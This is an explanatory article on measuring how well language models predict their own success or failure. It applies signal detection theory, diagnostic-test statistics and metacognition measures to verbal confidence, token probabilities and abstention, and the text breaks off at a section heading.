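# Are language models more trustworthy when predicting their own failure than their success?

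## What a model's forecast of its own success or failure is

A language model is an AI system that produces text in reply to a question or instruction; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. A model's wrong answers can read as fluently as its right ones, but it can give some sign of whether an answer is right. It can state a percentage chance that the answer is right or put "I think" in front of it, and sometimes it writes "I don't know" instead of answering. Researchers have borrowed methods from the psychology of memory and perception to find out how far people can trust these signs.

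A language model can signal in several ways whether a particular answer is likely to be right, and those signals may disagree. For example, one question in SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 difficult factual questions, is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) turned it into a multiple-choice item with the options Pauling, Sugeno (the correct answer), Tanaka and, as an obviously unrelated fourth, Golden Gate. Suppose a model picks Tanaka. It might reply with a bare "3" or with "I think it was Tanaka". If asked how sure it is, it might put its chance of being right at 60 per cent, even though it gave the "3" a probability of only 45 per cent as it wrote the answer. It might keep its answer when offered the chance to take it back, but it might have chosen "I don't know" if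 that had been a fifth option from the start.

A success forecast is any signal from the model that its answer or attempt will turn out right, and a failure forecast is any signal that it will turn out wrong. A signal that comes after the answer is still a forecast, because nobody has marked the answer yet.

Choosing Tanaka over Sugeno is a type-1 judgement, which is a judgement about the world. Judging whether "Tanaka" is right is a type-2 judgement, which is a judgement about the answer itself. The terms come from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how observers tell a signal from noise. In a typical type-1 experiment, a person reports whether a faint light appeared, and reporting a light that was there counts as a "hit". *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder* (Hohendorf and Bauer, 2023) describes the type-2 equivalent, in which a correct answer replaces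 the light and high confidence replaces the report of it. A person who correctly reports no light, with high confidence, therefore makes both a type-1 "correct rejection" and a type-2 hit.

### The signals and who can read them

Verbal confidence is the confidence a model states, in words or as a number, when asked. Kumaran and colleagues collected it in a separate pass after the model had answered. They showed each model the question, the options and its own earlier choice, and had it pick one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. Anyone who can send the model a message can collect this signal, but the model usually doesn't give it unasked.

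Token-probability confidence needs no extra question, because it comes into being as the model writes. A model builds its text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. For a multiple-choice item, the probability of the chosen option's number can serve directly. A longer answer has many tokens, and *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) uses the average of their log-probabilities,

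$$\frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n}{n},$$

where $n$ counts the tokens in the answer and $p_k$ is the probability the model gave to token number $k$ in view of the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give an average of about −0.34, equivalent to 0.71 per token. Simply multiplying them would give 0.36, and would make long answers look doubtful merely for being long.

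Far fewer people can read this second signal. Someone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) on their own machines can always compute it, but everyone else depends on what the provider's interface returns. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message saying that the interface does not support token probabilities for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. On Google's forum, a developer reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that these models do not return token probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does. Even researchers using an open-weight model can lack these numbers if they reach it through a hosting service that leaves them out. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Wrong with Confidence* and had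 to judge uncertainty from the text alone.

Sadi and colleagues studied the hedging that a model produces unprompted because ordinary users see it as part of the answer. Their raters coded an answer as hedged if it used "I think" or "might", qualified if it used "likely" or "generally", and assertive if it used "definitely". They also had to decide how to code plain statements such as "It was Tanaka", since the absence of a hedge may or may not indicate confidence, and they coded these as qualified.

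A researcher can also replace the rating with a decision. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) followed each multiple-choice answer by asking the model, in two separate probes, whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet that it was correct. Only the person running the probes sees the results, unless a developer builds them into a product. When a model says "I don't know" instead of answering, any reader can see it. Kumaran and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth answer option, which made it easy to count.

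Models can also make forecasts before any attempt. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for the probability that they would solve a given Python programming task and had them attempt it separately. In another experiment, they offered models a series of work contracts, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure, and recorded which ones the models accepted. In one part of Cacioli's battery, the model chooses between answering directly, requesting a hint for half credit, and declining for a quarter credit. The person or program assigning a task can use such a forecast to send the task elsewhere. However, a reasoning model can solve a short task in hidden reasoning before it states its forecast, so the forecast no longer comes before the attempt. Barkan and colleagues allowed no hidden reasoning on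 short tasks. On long software tasks, they asked again after every step, so some forecasts came during an attempt.

### Forecast against outcome

Whatever the signal, a researcher can compare it with the outcome. Two possible forecasts and two possible outcomes make a table with four cells. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) treats this table as the starting point for every measure of how well people judge their own performance. The table below shows invented counts for a model that has answered 100 questions.

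| | Success forecast | Failure forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | 54 (type-2 hits) | 6 (type-2 misses) | 60 |
| Answer incorrect | 24 (type-2 false alarms) | 16 (type-2 correct rejections) | 40 |

The model got 60 of the 100 tasks right, so its base accuracy, the share of tasks it gets right before any are filtered out, is 60 per cent. Base accuracy describes only the type-1 answers. The type-2 hit rate is the share of correct answers that the model marks as successes, here 54 of 60, or 90 per cent. The type-2 false-alarm rate is the share of incorrect answers that it also marks as successes, here 24 of 40, or 60 per cent. The "alarm" is the claim of success, so a type-2 false alarm wrongly reassures the user. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) defines both rates the same way for models that answer yes or no when asked whether their answer was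 correct.

Both rates are calculated across the rows, where the outcome is already known. A user has a forecast and wants to know the outcome, so they need the rates calculated down the columns. These give the predictive value of each forecast, which depends on the model's base accuracy as well as the two row rates.

Sensitivity is how well the signal separates correct answers from incorrect ones. A model that predicts success on every answer has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100 per cent, and no sensitivity. The criterion, or bias, is how much evidence the model needs before it predicts success. The more lenient the criterion, the higher both rates, and overconfidence is another name for a criterion that is too lenient. Fleming and Lau give the example of a person who, out of shyness, rates every answer as low confidence but may still be able to tell good answers from bad. The ratings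 alone would not reveal that ability, so sensitivity and criterion need separate measures.

Filling in the table takes two decisions. The first is what threshold separates a success forecast from a failure forecast when the signal is graded. If the model puts its chance of success at 60 per cent, that is a success forecast when the analyst sets the threshold at 50 per cent and a failure forecast when the threshold is 80. Each threshold gives its own pair of rates, and plotting all the pairs gives a curve called the type-2 ROC. When the signal is a hedge or a withdrawn answer, the model's own behaviour sets the threshold.

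The other decision concerns "I don't know", which leaves no answer to mark. Checking whether the forecast of failure was true requires getting an answer anyway. Kumaran and colleagues first put the same 1,000 questions to each model without the fifth option. The forced answer is an imperfect stand-in for the withheld one, because with some sampling settings a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. But without a stand-in, the right-hand column stays empty and nobody can tell whether an "I don't know" avoided a wrong answer or withheld a right one.

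### Declining for lack of knowledge and declining on principle

A model may also decline because the request looks harmful. A model that won't explain how to pick a certain lock may still be able to. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, call this safety refusal and separate it from epistemic abstention, in which the model lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. Only epistemic abstention is a failure forecast, because it is a statement about the model's ability.

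The field uses "abstention" more loosely than that. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines it as any refusal to answer and sorts the reasons by whether they lie in the question, the model's knowledge or human values. This broad definition is useful to a designer who wants one mechanism for every case in which a system should hold back. But when judging forecasts, it would count safety refusals as predictions of failure on tasks the model could have done, making the model's failure forecasts look less accurate than they are. Abstention should therefore mean only declining to answer for lack of knowledge or certainty here.

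The wording of a refusal does not always show whether the model means "cannot" or "should not". *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) sorts refusals by their stated grounds. Its "cannot" category covers a missing capability, an event later than the model's training data, and a fact that nobody knows. Its "should not" category includes instructions from the developer that forbid the task. Some refusals state no grounds, and *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) calls these bare refusals. For example, "I can't help with that", in reply to a question about drug doses, could be either kind. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), which deals with questions about images, labels such cases generic refusals, separate from evidence-based and safety-based ones.

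Some replies mix refusal with an answer. Wen and colleagues count "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention, whereas *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* counts any reply that commits to an answer as an attempt, even if it also contains refusal language. Requests for clarification are harder to classify. Sadi and colleagues shortened a question about Geronimo's tribe to "Of which tribe was this chief?" and counted it as an abstention when a model only asked which chief was meant. Such a reply signals that an answer to the shortened question would be unreliable, but not whether the model could name Geronimo's tribe.

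### Judging an answer and acting on the judgement

Psychologists drew a related distinction well before language models existed. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, described the mind as having an object level, which does the remembering, and a meta-level, which keeps a model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, and control is the flow in the other direction. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, turned this into a procedure. A witness who is asked a question retrieves a best candidate answer, and monitoring assigns it a probability of being correct. Control then compares that probability with a criterion, which depends on the gains from a right answer and the losses from a wrong one. The witness volunteers the answer if the probability meets the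 criterion and otherwise says "I don't remember".

Verbal confidence and token probability are closer to monitoring. Keeping or withdrawing an answer, abstaining, and accepting a contract are acts of control, and each combines a judgement with a policy. In the contracts of Barkan and colleagues, a model with probability $p$ of success earns $p - (1 - p)$ dollars on average, so it should accept whenever $p$ is above one half. If the penalty for failure were four dollars instead of one, the break-even point would be 80 per cent. A model that put its chances at 60 per cent should then accept the first contract and decline the second, even though its estimate of its chances is the same. An "I don't know" can likewise reflect cautious instructions as much as weak evidence. In the abstention test of Kumaran and colleagues, the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although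 all of them had one.

None of this requires a model to have insight into its own workings. Nelson and Narens treated people's reports about themselves as data to be explained, and compared this to an optics specialist examining a telescope to learn where its image is accurate and where it is distorted. Researchers can study a model's forecasts in the same way.

A model's forecasts may be equally distorted in both directions, or the model may be more trustworthy when it predicts its own failure than when it predicts its success. This matters because the two forecasts prompt different actions and have different consequences when they are wrong. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinical system that responds "I don't know" when key patient information is missing, which directs the case to a clinician. If the system wrongly predicts failure, a clinician spends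 time on a case it would have got right, whereas if it wrongly predicts success, a wrong answer may reach the patient unchecked. A hospital that knew which forecast to believe could decide whether to assign its clinicians to the cases the system hands over or to the ones it answers with confidence.

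## Deciding what more trustworthy means

Which forecast the hospital should believe depends on what it wants. It may want the forecast that comes true more often. If it already knows how often the model is right overall, it may want the forecast that adds most to that knowledge. Or it may worry mainly about mistakes that reach patients without a warning. Even for the same model, the answer can differ depending on the goal.

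The invented model that answered 100 questions marks 90 per cent of its correct answers and 60 per cent of its incorrect ones as successes. Suppose those rates stay the same while the questions get easier or harder.

### How often each forecast comes true

The predictive value of a forecast is the probability that it turns out true. Doctors need the same quantity for medical tests. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, give formulas that carry over directly. If $a$ is base accuracy, $H$ the type-2 hit rate and $F$ the type-2 false-alarm rate, the predictive values of a success forecast and a failure forecast are

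$$PV_{\text{success}} = \frac{Ha}{Ha + F(1-a)}, \qquad PV_{\text{failure}} = \frac{(1-F)(1-a)}{(1-F)(1-a) + (1-H)a}.$$

(Medical papers call $H$ the "sensitivity" of a test. Here the word keeps its earlier meaning.)

On 1,000 questions with a base accuracy of 90 per cent, the model gets 900 right and 100 wrong. It predicts success on 810 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones, so its success predictions are correct 810 times out of 870, or 93 per cent of the time. It predicts failure on the other 130 answers, but 90 of those are right, so its failure predictions are correct only 31 per cent of the time. On harder questions, its failure predictions are correct more often than its success predictions.

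| Base accuracy | Success forecasts that come true | Failure forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 31% |
| 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 20% | 27% | 94% |

The two columns would be equal at a base accuracy of about 62 per cent. Success forecasts come true more often above that level, and failure forecasts come true more often below it, even though the model judges its answers equally well at every level.

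Altman and Bland show the same reversal with a liver scan. Three quarters of the patients in the original study had a diseased liver. An abnormal scan was right for 231 of 263 patients (88 per cent), and a normal scan was right for 54 of 81 (67 per cent). In a clinic where a quarter of patients had the disease, an abnormal scan would be right 45 per cent of the time and a normal scan 95 per cent.

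Base accuracy can vary even more than this between subjects. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false or unsupported statements in model output, found such statements in 2.5 per cent of answers about common sense and 93 per cent of answers about science. If every other answer counted as correct and the example model kept its two rates in both subjects, its predictions of failure would be correct 9 per cent of the time on common sense and 98 per cent of the time on science.

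### How far each forecast moves the odds

A forecast can often be right and still be worthless. If a model has a base accuracy $a$ of 20 per cent and predicts failure at random, its failure forecasts will be right 80 per cent of the time. Altman and Bland therefore suggest looking at the difference between the probabilities before and after the test. This difference is $PV_{\text{success}} - a$ for a success forecast and $PV_{\text{failure}} - (1-a)$ for a failure forecast.

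At 90 per cent base accuracy, a success forecast from the example model raises the probability of a correct answer from 90 to 93 per cent, a gain of 3 points. A failure forecast raises the probability of an incorrect answer from 10 to 31 per cent, a gain of 21 points. At 50 per cent base accuracy, the gains are 10 points for a success forecast and 30 for a failure forecast, and at 20 per cent they are 7 and 14. The failure forecast therefore changes the probability more at all three base accuracies, including 90 per cent, where the questions are easy and the failure forecast is usually wrong.

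A little algebra explains why. Both gains have the same numerator:

$$\frac{a(1-a)(H-F)}{\text{share of answers marked as successes}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{a(1-a)(H-F)}{\text{share of answers marked as failures}}.$$

If the model forecasts better than chance, the forecast it makes less often must have the larger gain. On the easy questions, it forecasts success for 87 per cent of its answers and failure for 13 per cent, so the gain from a failure forecast is almost seven times as large.

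These gains still depend on base accuracy. The likelihood ratio avoids that, provided the hit rate and false-alarm rate hold steady. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, define it as the probability of a result in people with the disease divided by its probability in people without it. For the two forecasts this gives

$$LR_{\text{success}} = \frac{H}{F} = \frac{0.9}{0.6} = 1.5, \qquad LR_{\text{failure}} = \frac{1-F}{1-H} = \frac{0.4}{0.1} = 4.$$

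Each ratio multiplies the prior odds, which are the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its opposite. On the easy questions the odds of failure start at 1 to 9. A failure forecast makes them 4 to 9, which is the 31 per cent in the table. On the hardest questions they start at 4 to 1 and become 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. (A medical paper would state the failure ratio the other way up, as 0.25, because it would follow the odds of success throughout.)

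By this measure, the failure forecast is more informative than the success forecast at every level of difficulty, but that alone is not a reason to act on it. Altman and Bland warn that a test can have a high likelihood ratio even when a positive result is a poor sign of disease. This is true of the failure forecast on easy questions, where a hospital that threw out every answer marked as a failure would lose 90 correct answers to remove 40 incorrect ones. A ratio of 4 is also not large by medical standards. Deeks and Altman count a result as strong evidence in most circumstances when its ratio is above 10 or below 0.1.

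### How many failures come with a warning

The failure forecasts catch a share $1 - F$ of all failures, which is 40 per cent for the example model. The model marks the other 60 per cent of its incorrect answers as successes. A user who sees a correct failure forecast learns about that one answer but not about the failures the model missed. For example, a model with 100 incorrect answers could flag one of them and no correct answers. Its failure forecasts would then have a predictive value of 100 per cent and an infinite likelihood ratio, even though it had marked 99 incorrect answers as successes.

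Deeks and Altman give a less extreme case from medicine. Among patients with obstructive airway disease, 28 per cent had smoked at least the equivalent of a pack a day for 40 years, compared with 1.4 per cent of people without the disease. Having smoked that much is strong evidence of the disease, since it multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio of about 20. But 72 per cent of the patients had smoked less, and not having smoked that much lowers the odds of disease only to 0.73 times what they were.

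Some language models give almost no warnings. In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli (2026) asked 20 models whether to keep or withdraw their answers to 452 two-option questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 24 questions wrong and kept 23 of those answers. With so few errors, the true share of wrong answers it keeps could be as low as 80 per cent. But its withdrawals were unrelated to whether the answer was correct, so there is little sign that it would catch a larger share of errors on a longer test.

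DeepSeek-R1 did the reverse in the same experiment and withdrew all but 24 of its answers. The 24 it kept were all correct, and it withdrew all six of its incorrect answers, so both its success forecasts and its share of failures caught look perfect. But it also withdrew 95 per cent of its correct answers, and only about 1 in 70 of the answers it withdrew was wrong. Because it made only six errors, 24 answers picked at random would all have been correct about 72 per cent of the time.

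Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, publishes a related figure for its AA-Omniscience benchmark. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. The remaining share is responses in which the model abstained or otherwise held back from a wrong answer. This resembles the share of failures caught, but it counts every abstention as justified, even when the model would have been right. A model that abstained on every question would have a hallucination rate of zero.

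### How caution alone can make one forecast look better

In the reverse example, a second model marks 40 per cent of its correct answers and 10 per cent of its incorrect ones as successes. Its likelihood ratios are 4 for success and 1.5 for failure, the first model's ratios swapped. At 50 per cent base accuracy, its success forecasts are right 80 per cent of the time and its failure forecasts 60 per cent. It catches 90 per cent of its failures, compared with the first model's 40 per cent, but it also marks 60 per cent of its correct answers as failures.

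The two models may be equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, even though the first seems better at predicting its failures and the second its successes. In the simplest version of signal detection theory, a model has more or less evidence that each answer is right, and it predicts success when the evidence exceeds a threshold, called its criterion. The evidence follows one bell curve for correct answers and another, centred lower but equally wide, for incorrect ones. The distance between the two centres in standard deviations, $d'$, measures the model's sensitivity and is about 1.03 for both models. They differ only in their criterion, and moving it changes everything in the table below without changing $d'$.

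| Criterion | Correct answers marked as successes | Incorrect answers marked as successes | Likelihood ratio, success | Likelihood ratio, failure | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very lenient | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 9.7 | 10% |
| Lenient (first model) | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 4 | 40% |
| Neutral | 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 70% |
| Strict (second model) | 40% | 10% | 4 | 1.5 | 90% |
| Very strict | 10% | 1% | 9.7 | 1.1 | 99% |

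An overconfident model has a lenient criterion, so it predicts failure only when the evidence is very poor. This alone makes its failure forecasts more informative than its success forecasts, without any special insight into its failures. For any model that does better than chance, the failure forecast has the larger likelihood ratio whenever $H + F$ is greater than 1. On an even mix of correct and incorrect answers, this means that the forecast the model makes less often is the more informative one. The advantage vanishes at the neutral criterion because the curves have equal width. If confidence were more spread out on incorrect answers than on correct ones, some difference between the forecasts could remain there.

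Combining the two ratios does not remove the effect of the criterion either. *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, a review of the statistics used in medicine, lists a "diagnostic odds ratio", which here is the success ratio multiplied by the failure ratio. It is 6 for both example models, but 5.3 at the neutral criterion and nearly 11 at either extreme.

Research on eyewitnesses had the same problem for decades. Researchers judged police line-ups by the diagnosticity ratio, which is again $H/F$, the rate at which witnesses pick guilty suspects divided by the rate at which they pick innocent ones. Rotello and Chen (2016), in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*, showed that the ratio rises as witnesses become more reluctant to pick anyone, even if they are no better at telling the guilty from the innocent. *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model*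 describes the same effect. A worse witness can even have a higher ratio than a better one. For example, a witness with a $d'$ of 1 who picks 9 per cent of guilty and 1 per cent of innocent suspects has a ratio of about 9, whereas one with a $d'$ of 1.5 and a neutral criterion has a ratio of 3.4.

The confusion affected advice about real line-ups. When witnesses see photographs one at a time, an identification raises the probability of guilt more than when they see all the photographs together. Rotello and Chen think this is most likely because the one-at-a-time procedure makes witnesses more cautious, since it does not make them better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. The reason should matter to someone choosing between procedures, but it may not matter to a juror, because an identification that is reliable because of caution is as good evidence as one that is equally reliable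 because of a good memory. Likewise, a hospital can rely on its measured ratios as long as its model and instructions stay the same, but a new prompt that makes the model more cautious could give the advantage to the other forecast.

Real models fit the pattern. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* asked each model trivia questions and, separately, whether it knew the answers. The published percentages let us calculate the likelihood ratios and the share of failures caught for three commercial models from late 2025 and two small open-weight models.

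| Model | Base accuracy | Says it knows | Success forecasts that come true | Failure forecasts that come true | Likelihood ratio, success | Likelihood ratio, failure | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 93% | 88% | 46% | 1.2 | 4.9 | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | 93% | 23% | 1.1 | 3.8 | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 82% | 96% | 18% | 1.6 | 3.0 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% | 36% | 67% | 59% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 76% |
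| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 18% | 46% | 67% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 85% |

The three commercial models usually claim to know the answer, and their failure forecasts have the larger ratio. The success forecasts have the larger ratio for the two Qwen models, which usually claim not to know. Differences in criterion would be enough to produce this pattern, although these figures don't rule out that some of the models judge one kind of answer better.

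### Comparing models and benchmarks of different difficulty

Failure forecasts from Qwen2.5 3B have a higher predictive value than those from GPT 5.2, coming true 67 per cent of the time against 46. But *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* reports a $d'$ of only 0.29 for Qwen2.5 3B, against 0.94 for GPT 5.2. Qwen2.5 3B got 64 per cent of the questions wrong, so its failure forecast raises the probability of a wrong answer by only about 2 points. A failure forecast from GPT 5.2 raises it from 15 to 46 per cent. If both models got half the questions right and kept their likelihood ratios, Qwen's failure forecasts would come true 52 per cent of the time and GPT 5.2's 83 per cent.

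The same thing happens when one model is tested on two benchmarks. A high predictive value for failure may mean only that the benchmark is hard. Psychiatric research uses a similar measure, the Knowledge Corruption Index, which is the share of a person's high-confidence answers that are incorrect, or $1 - PV_{\text{success}}$. Hohendorf and Bauer list its dependence on performance in the underlying task as a limitation. Their review of confidence and mental disorder included only studies in which patients and healthy participants had performed about equally well on that task. Someone comparing two models can similarly choose questions on which the models' base accuracies match.

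Likelihood ratios vary less between populations than predictive values do, but they can change too. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain that most diseases are matters of degree and that tests go wrong most often near the borderline. A test therefore looks more accurate in a study that compares very ill people with healthy ones. In their hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection detects 97 per cent of infections and clears 97 per cent of uninfected people in a study of hospital patients. In the general population, the figures are 72 and 92 per cent. If 10 per cent of a doctor's patients have an infection, a positive result means a 78 per cent chance of infection using the hospital figures, but 50 per cent using the general population figures.

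A benchmark can similarly make a model's forecasts look more informative than they are by mixing very easy questions with very hard ones. For example, a model might predict success on every common-sense question and failure on every science question, the two subjects in *HalluScan*. With equal numbers of answers from each subject, its likelihood ratios would be about 36 for success and 15 for failure, both strong evidence by medical standards. But within either subject it would make the same forecast every time, so a hospital that used the model only for science questions could not use the forecasts to tell right answers from wrong ones. Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend evaluating a test on the population in which it will be used, which for the hospital means marking the model's answers to the hospital's own questions.

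## Separating bias from the ability to tell right answers from wrong

A hospital's measured likelihood ratios do not show whether its model is good at recognising its own failures or just predicts success too readily. To tell these apart, the hospital needs a graded signal from the model, such as a stated percentage. It can then try different thresholds and see how the hit rate and the false-alarm rate change.

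### From marked answers to a curve

The hospital collects an answer and a confidence percentage for every question, then marks the answers, ideally without seeing the percentages. Suppose the invented model with 60 correct and 40 incorrect answers used only four percentages. For each one, the last two columns below show the model's rates when the hospital counts that percentage or higher as a success forecast.

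| Stated chance of being right | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Type-2 hit rate | Type-2 false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 24 | 4 | 40% | 10% |
| 80% | 18 | 8 | 70% | 30% |
| 60% | 12 | 12 | 90% | 60% |
| 30% | 6 | 16 | 100% | 100% |

A threshold of 60 per cent gives the model's original rates, and a threshold of 95 per cent gives those of the cautious model in the earlier comparison. The type-2 ROC shows all these pairs, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical. It starts at the bottom left, where no answer counts as a success forecast, and ends at the top right, where every answer does. If confidence has nothing to do with correctness, the curve follows the diagonal. The more the curve bows above the diagonal, the greater the area under it, called the type-2 AUROC. This area equals

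$$\text{AUROC} = P(C_{\text{right}} > C_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(C_{\text{right}} = C_{\text{wrong}}),$$

where $C_{\text{right}}$ and $C_{\text{wrong}}$ are the confidences of a randomly chosen correct answer and a randomly chosen incorrect one. The example has 60 × 40 = 2,400 such pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 1,560 of them and the two are tied in 480, so the AUROC is (1,560 + 240) / 2,400, or 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

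Fleming and Lau prefer this area to a simple correlation between confidence and correctness because a general habit of giving high or low ratings does not affect it. That is only true if the scale has enough levels. With a single yes-or-no forecast, the area is $(1 + H - F)/2$, which for this model is 0.70 at the 80 per cent threshold but 0.65 at the thresholds on either side. An AUROC calculated from keep-or-withdraw decisions is therefore not comparable with one calculated from percentages. The area also treats both ends of the scale alike, so a model that is unusually good at recognising its failures can have the same AUROC as one unusually good at recognising its successes.

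Because the AUROC leaves out the criterion, the hospital has to report that separately. Signal detection theory has a formula for each quantity at a given threshold:

$$d'_2 = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c_2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right].$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve: $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.9)$ is about 1.28. The type-2 criterion $c_2$ is −0.77 at the 60 per cent threshold, 0 at 80 and 0.77 at 95, where negative values are lenient and positive ones strict. The type-2 sensitivity $d'_2$ stays between 1.03 and 1.05 at all three thresholds. When the signal is a percentage, the hospital can also compare average confidence with base accuracy. Here average confidence is 68.4 per cent and base accuracy is 60 per cent, so the model is overconfident by 8.4 percentage points.

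The $d'_2$ stays steady because the invented counts come from two bell curves of equal width. On questions with two possible answers, if the evidence behind the answers follows such curves, the curves for correct and incorrect answers cannot have the same shape, because the observer switches answers at the criterion and each type-2 curve stops abruptly there. In *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013) calculated $d'_2$ for an ideal observer with a type-1 $d'$ of 1. It was 0.40 with one reasonable choice of thresholds and 0.95 with another, even though the observer had the same evidence and used all of it in both cases. With more extreme thresholds, $d'_2$ could be negative or larger than the type-1 $d'$. The AUROC is safer because calculating it requires no assumption about the shape of the curves.

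### Good calibration without any information

Many evaluations of language models report expected calibration error (ECE) instead. To calculate it, a researcher groups the answers by confidence and averages the gap between the confidence and the accuracy in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_j \frac{n_j}{N}\,\lvert f_j - a_j \rvert,$$

where $n_j$ of the $N$ answers are in group $j$, $f_j$ is their stated confidence and $a_j$ is the share that are correct. In the example, answers with 95 per cent confidence are right 86 per cent of the time and those with 30 per cent confidence are right 27 per cent of the time. The ECE over all four groups is 0.084.

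In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli uses two invented models to show the weakness of ECE. Model A gives 90 per cent confidence to every answer and gets 90 per cent right, so its ECE is zero. Model B gets 80 per cent right, with 95 per cent confidence in every correct answer and 60 per cent in every incorrect one. Its ECE is 0.16, because its confidence is 5 points too low on correct answers and 60 points too high on incorrect ones. Model A has the better ECE, but its confidence can't help a user decide which answers to check, so its AUROC is only 0.5. Model B's AUROC is 1, because a user could identify every mistake from its lower confidence.

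The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, does better on this pair. It is 0.09 for Model A and 0.074 for Model B, and lower is better. Fleming and Lau describe how to split it into parts:

$$\text{Brier} = a(1-a) + \text{calibration} - \text{resolution}.$$

Calibration here is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and resolution is how much accuracy varies across confidence levels. Model A has a resolution of 0 and Model B has 0.16, the highest possible at its base accuracy. The first term depends only on base accuracy $a$, so a model can also lower its score by getting more questions right. A model that got 95 per cent right and always stated 95 per cent would score 0.0475 and beat Model B, even though its confidence, like Model A's, would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

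Calibration still matters to a user who takes stated confidence literally. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine a person who gives 100 per cent confidence to every correct answer and 99 per cent to every incorrect one. This person's AUROC is perfect, but a user will probably trust a wrong answer given with 99 per cent confidence. A developer with enough marked answers can fix this by converting 99 per cent to 0, and can fix Model B in the same way. No conversion can separate Model A's right answers from its wrong ones, because they all have the same confidence.

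### Allowing for how hard the task is

The task limits how high sensitivity can be. On two-choice questions, a model that guesses blindly gets about half of them right, and nothing could distinguish its lucky guesses from its unlucky ones. Stronger evidence behind the answers raises the limit. In the standard bell-curve model, an ideal observer with no preference for either answer has a type-2 AUROC of about 0.66 when its type-1 $d'$ is 1 and it gets 69 per cent of answers right. When $d'$ is 3 and it gets 93 per cent right, the AUROC is about 0.90. A model may therefore have a higher AUROC on one test than on another only because the first test is easier.

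*A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2012) introduced a measure called meta-$d'$ to separate bias from the ability to tell right answers from wrong. As an example of the calculation, suppose a model labels sentences as positive or negative in tone and rates its confidence from 1 to 5.

1. Work out the type-1 $d'$ from the labels alone. It is $z$ of the share of positive sentences labelled positive, minus $z$ of the share of negative sentences labelled positive. The type-1 criterion $c$, which is minus half the sum of the same two values, measures any general preference for one label.
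2. Count the confidence ratings separately for correct and incorrect answers, and separately for each label.
3. Work out how an ideal observer would rate its answers. Such an observer is more confident the further its evidence lies from the point where it would switch labels, so $d'$ and $c$ determine its whole type-2 ROC.
4. Search for the value of $d'$ at which the ideal observer's ratings best fit the model's actual ratings, with $c/d'$ fixed at the observed value. This is meta-$d'$.
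5. Divide meta-$d'$ by $d'$ to get the M-ratio.

An M-ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings make full use of the evidence behind the answers. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 as a loss of 30 per cent of that evidence between the answer and the rating. Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, tested this idea by simulating an observer with a $d'$ of 2 and adding noise to the evidence for its ratings but not for its answers. The estimated $d'$ stayed at 2 and the ratio fell to about 0.64. The ratio can also exceed 1, for example if more evidence arrives after the answer.

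In *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (2025), Wang, Wu and colleagues applied a version of this method to language models by turning multiple-choice questions into two-choice ones. GPT-4's average M-ratio was 0.36 when it stated its confidence and 0.72 when they based confidence on how well its repeated answers agreed. An M-ratio therefore describes one confidence signal, and another signal from the same model may be much better.

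### GPT-5, DeepSeek and Mistral on two-choice tasks

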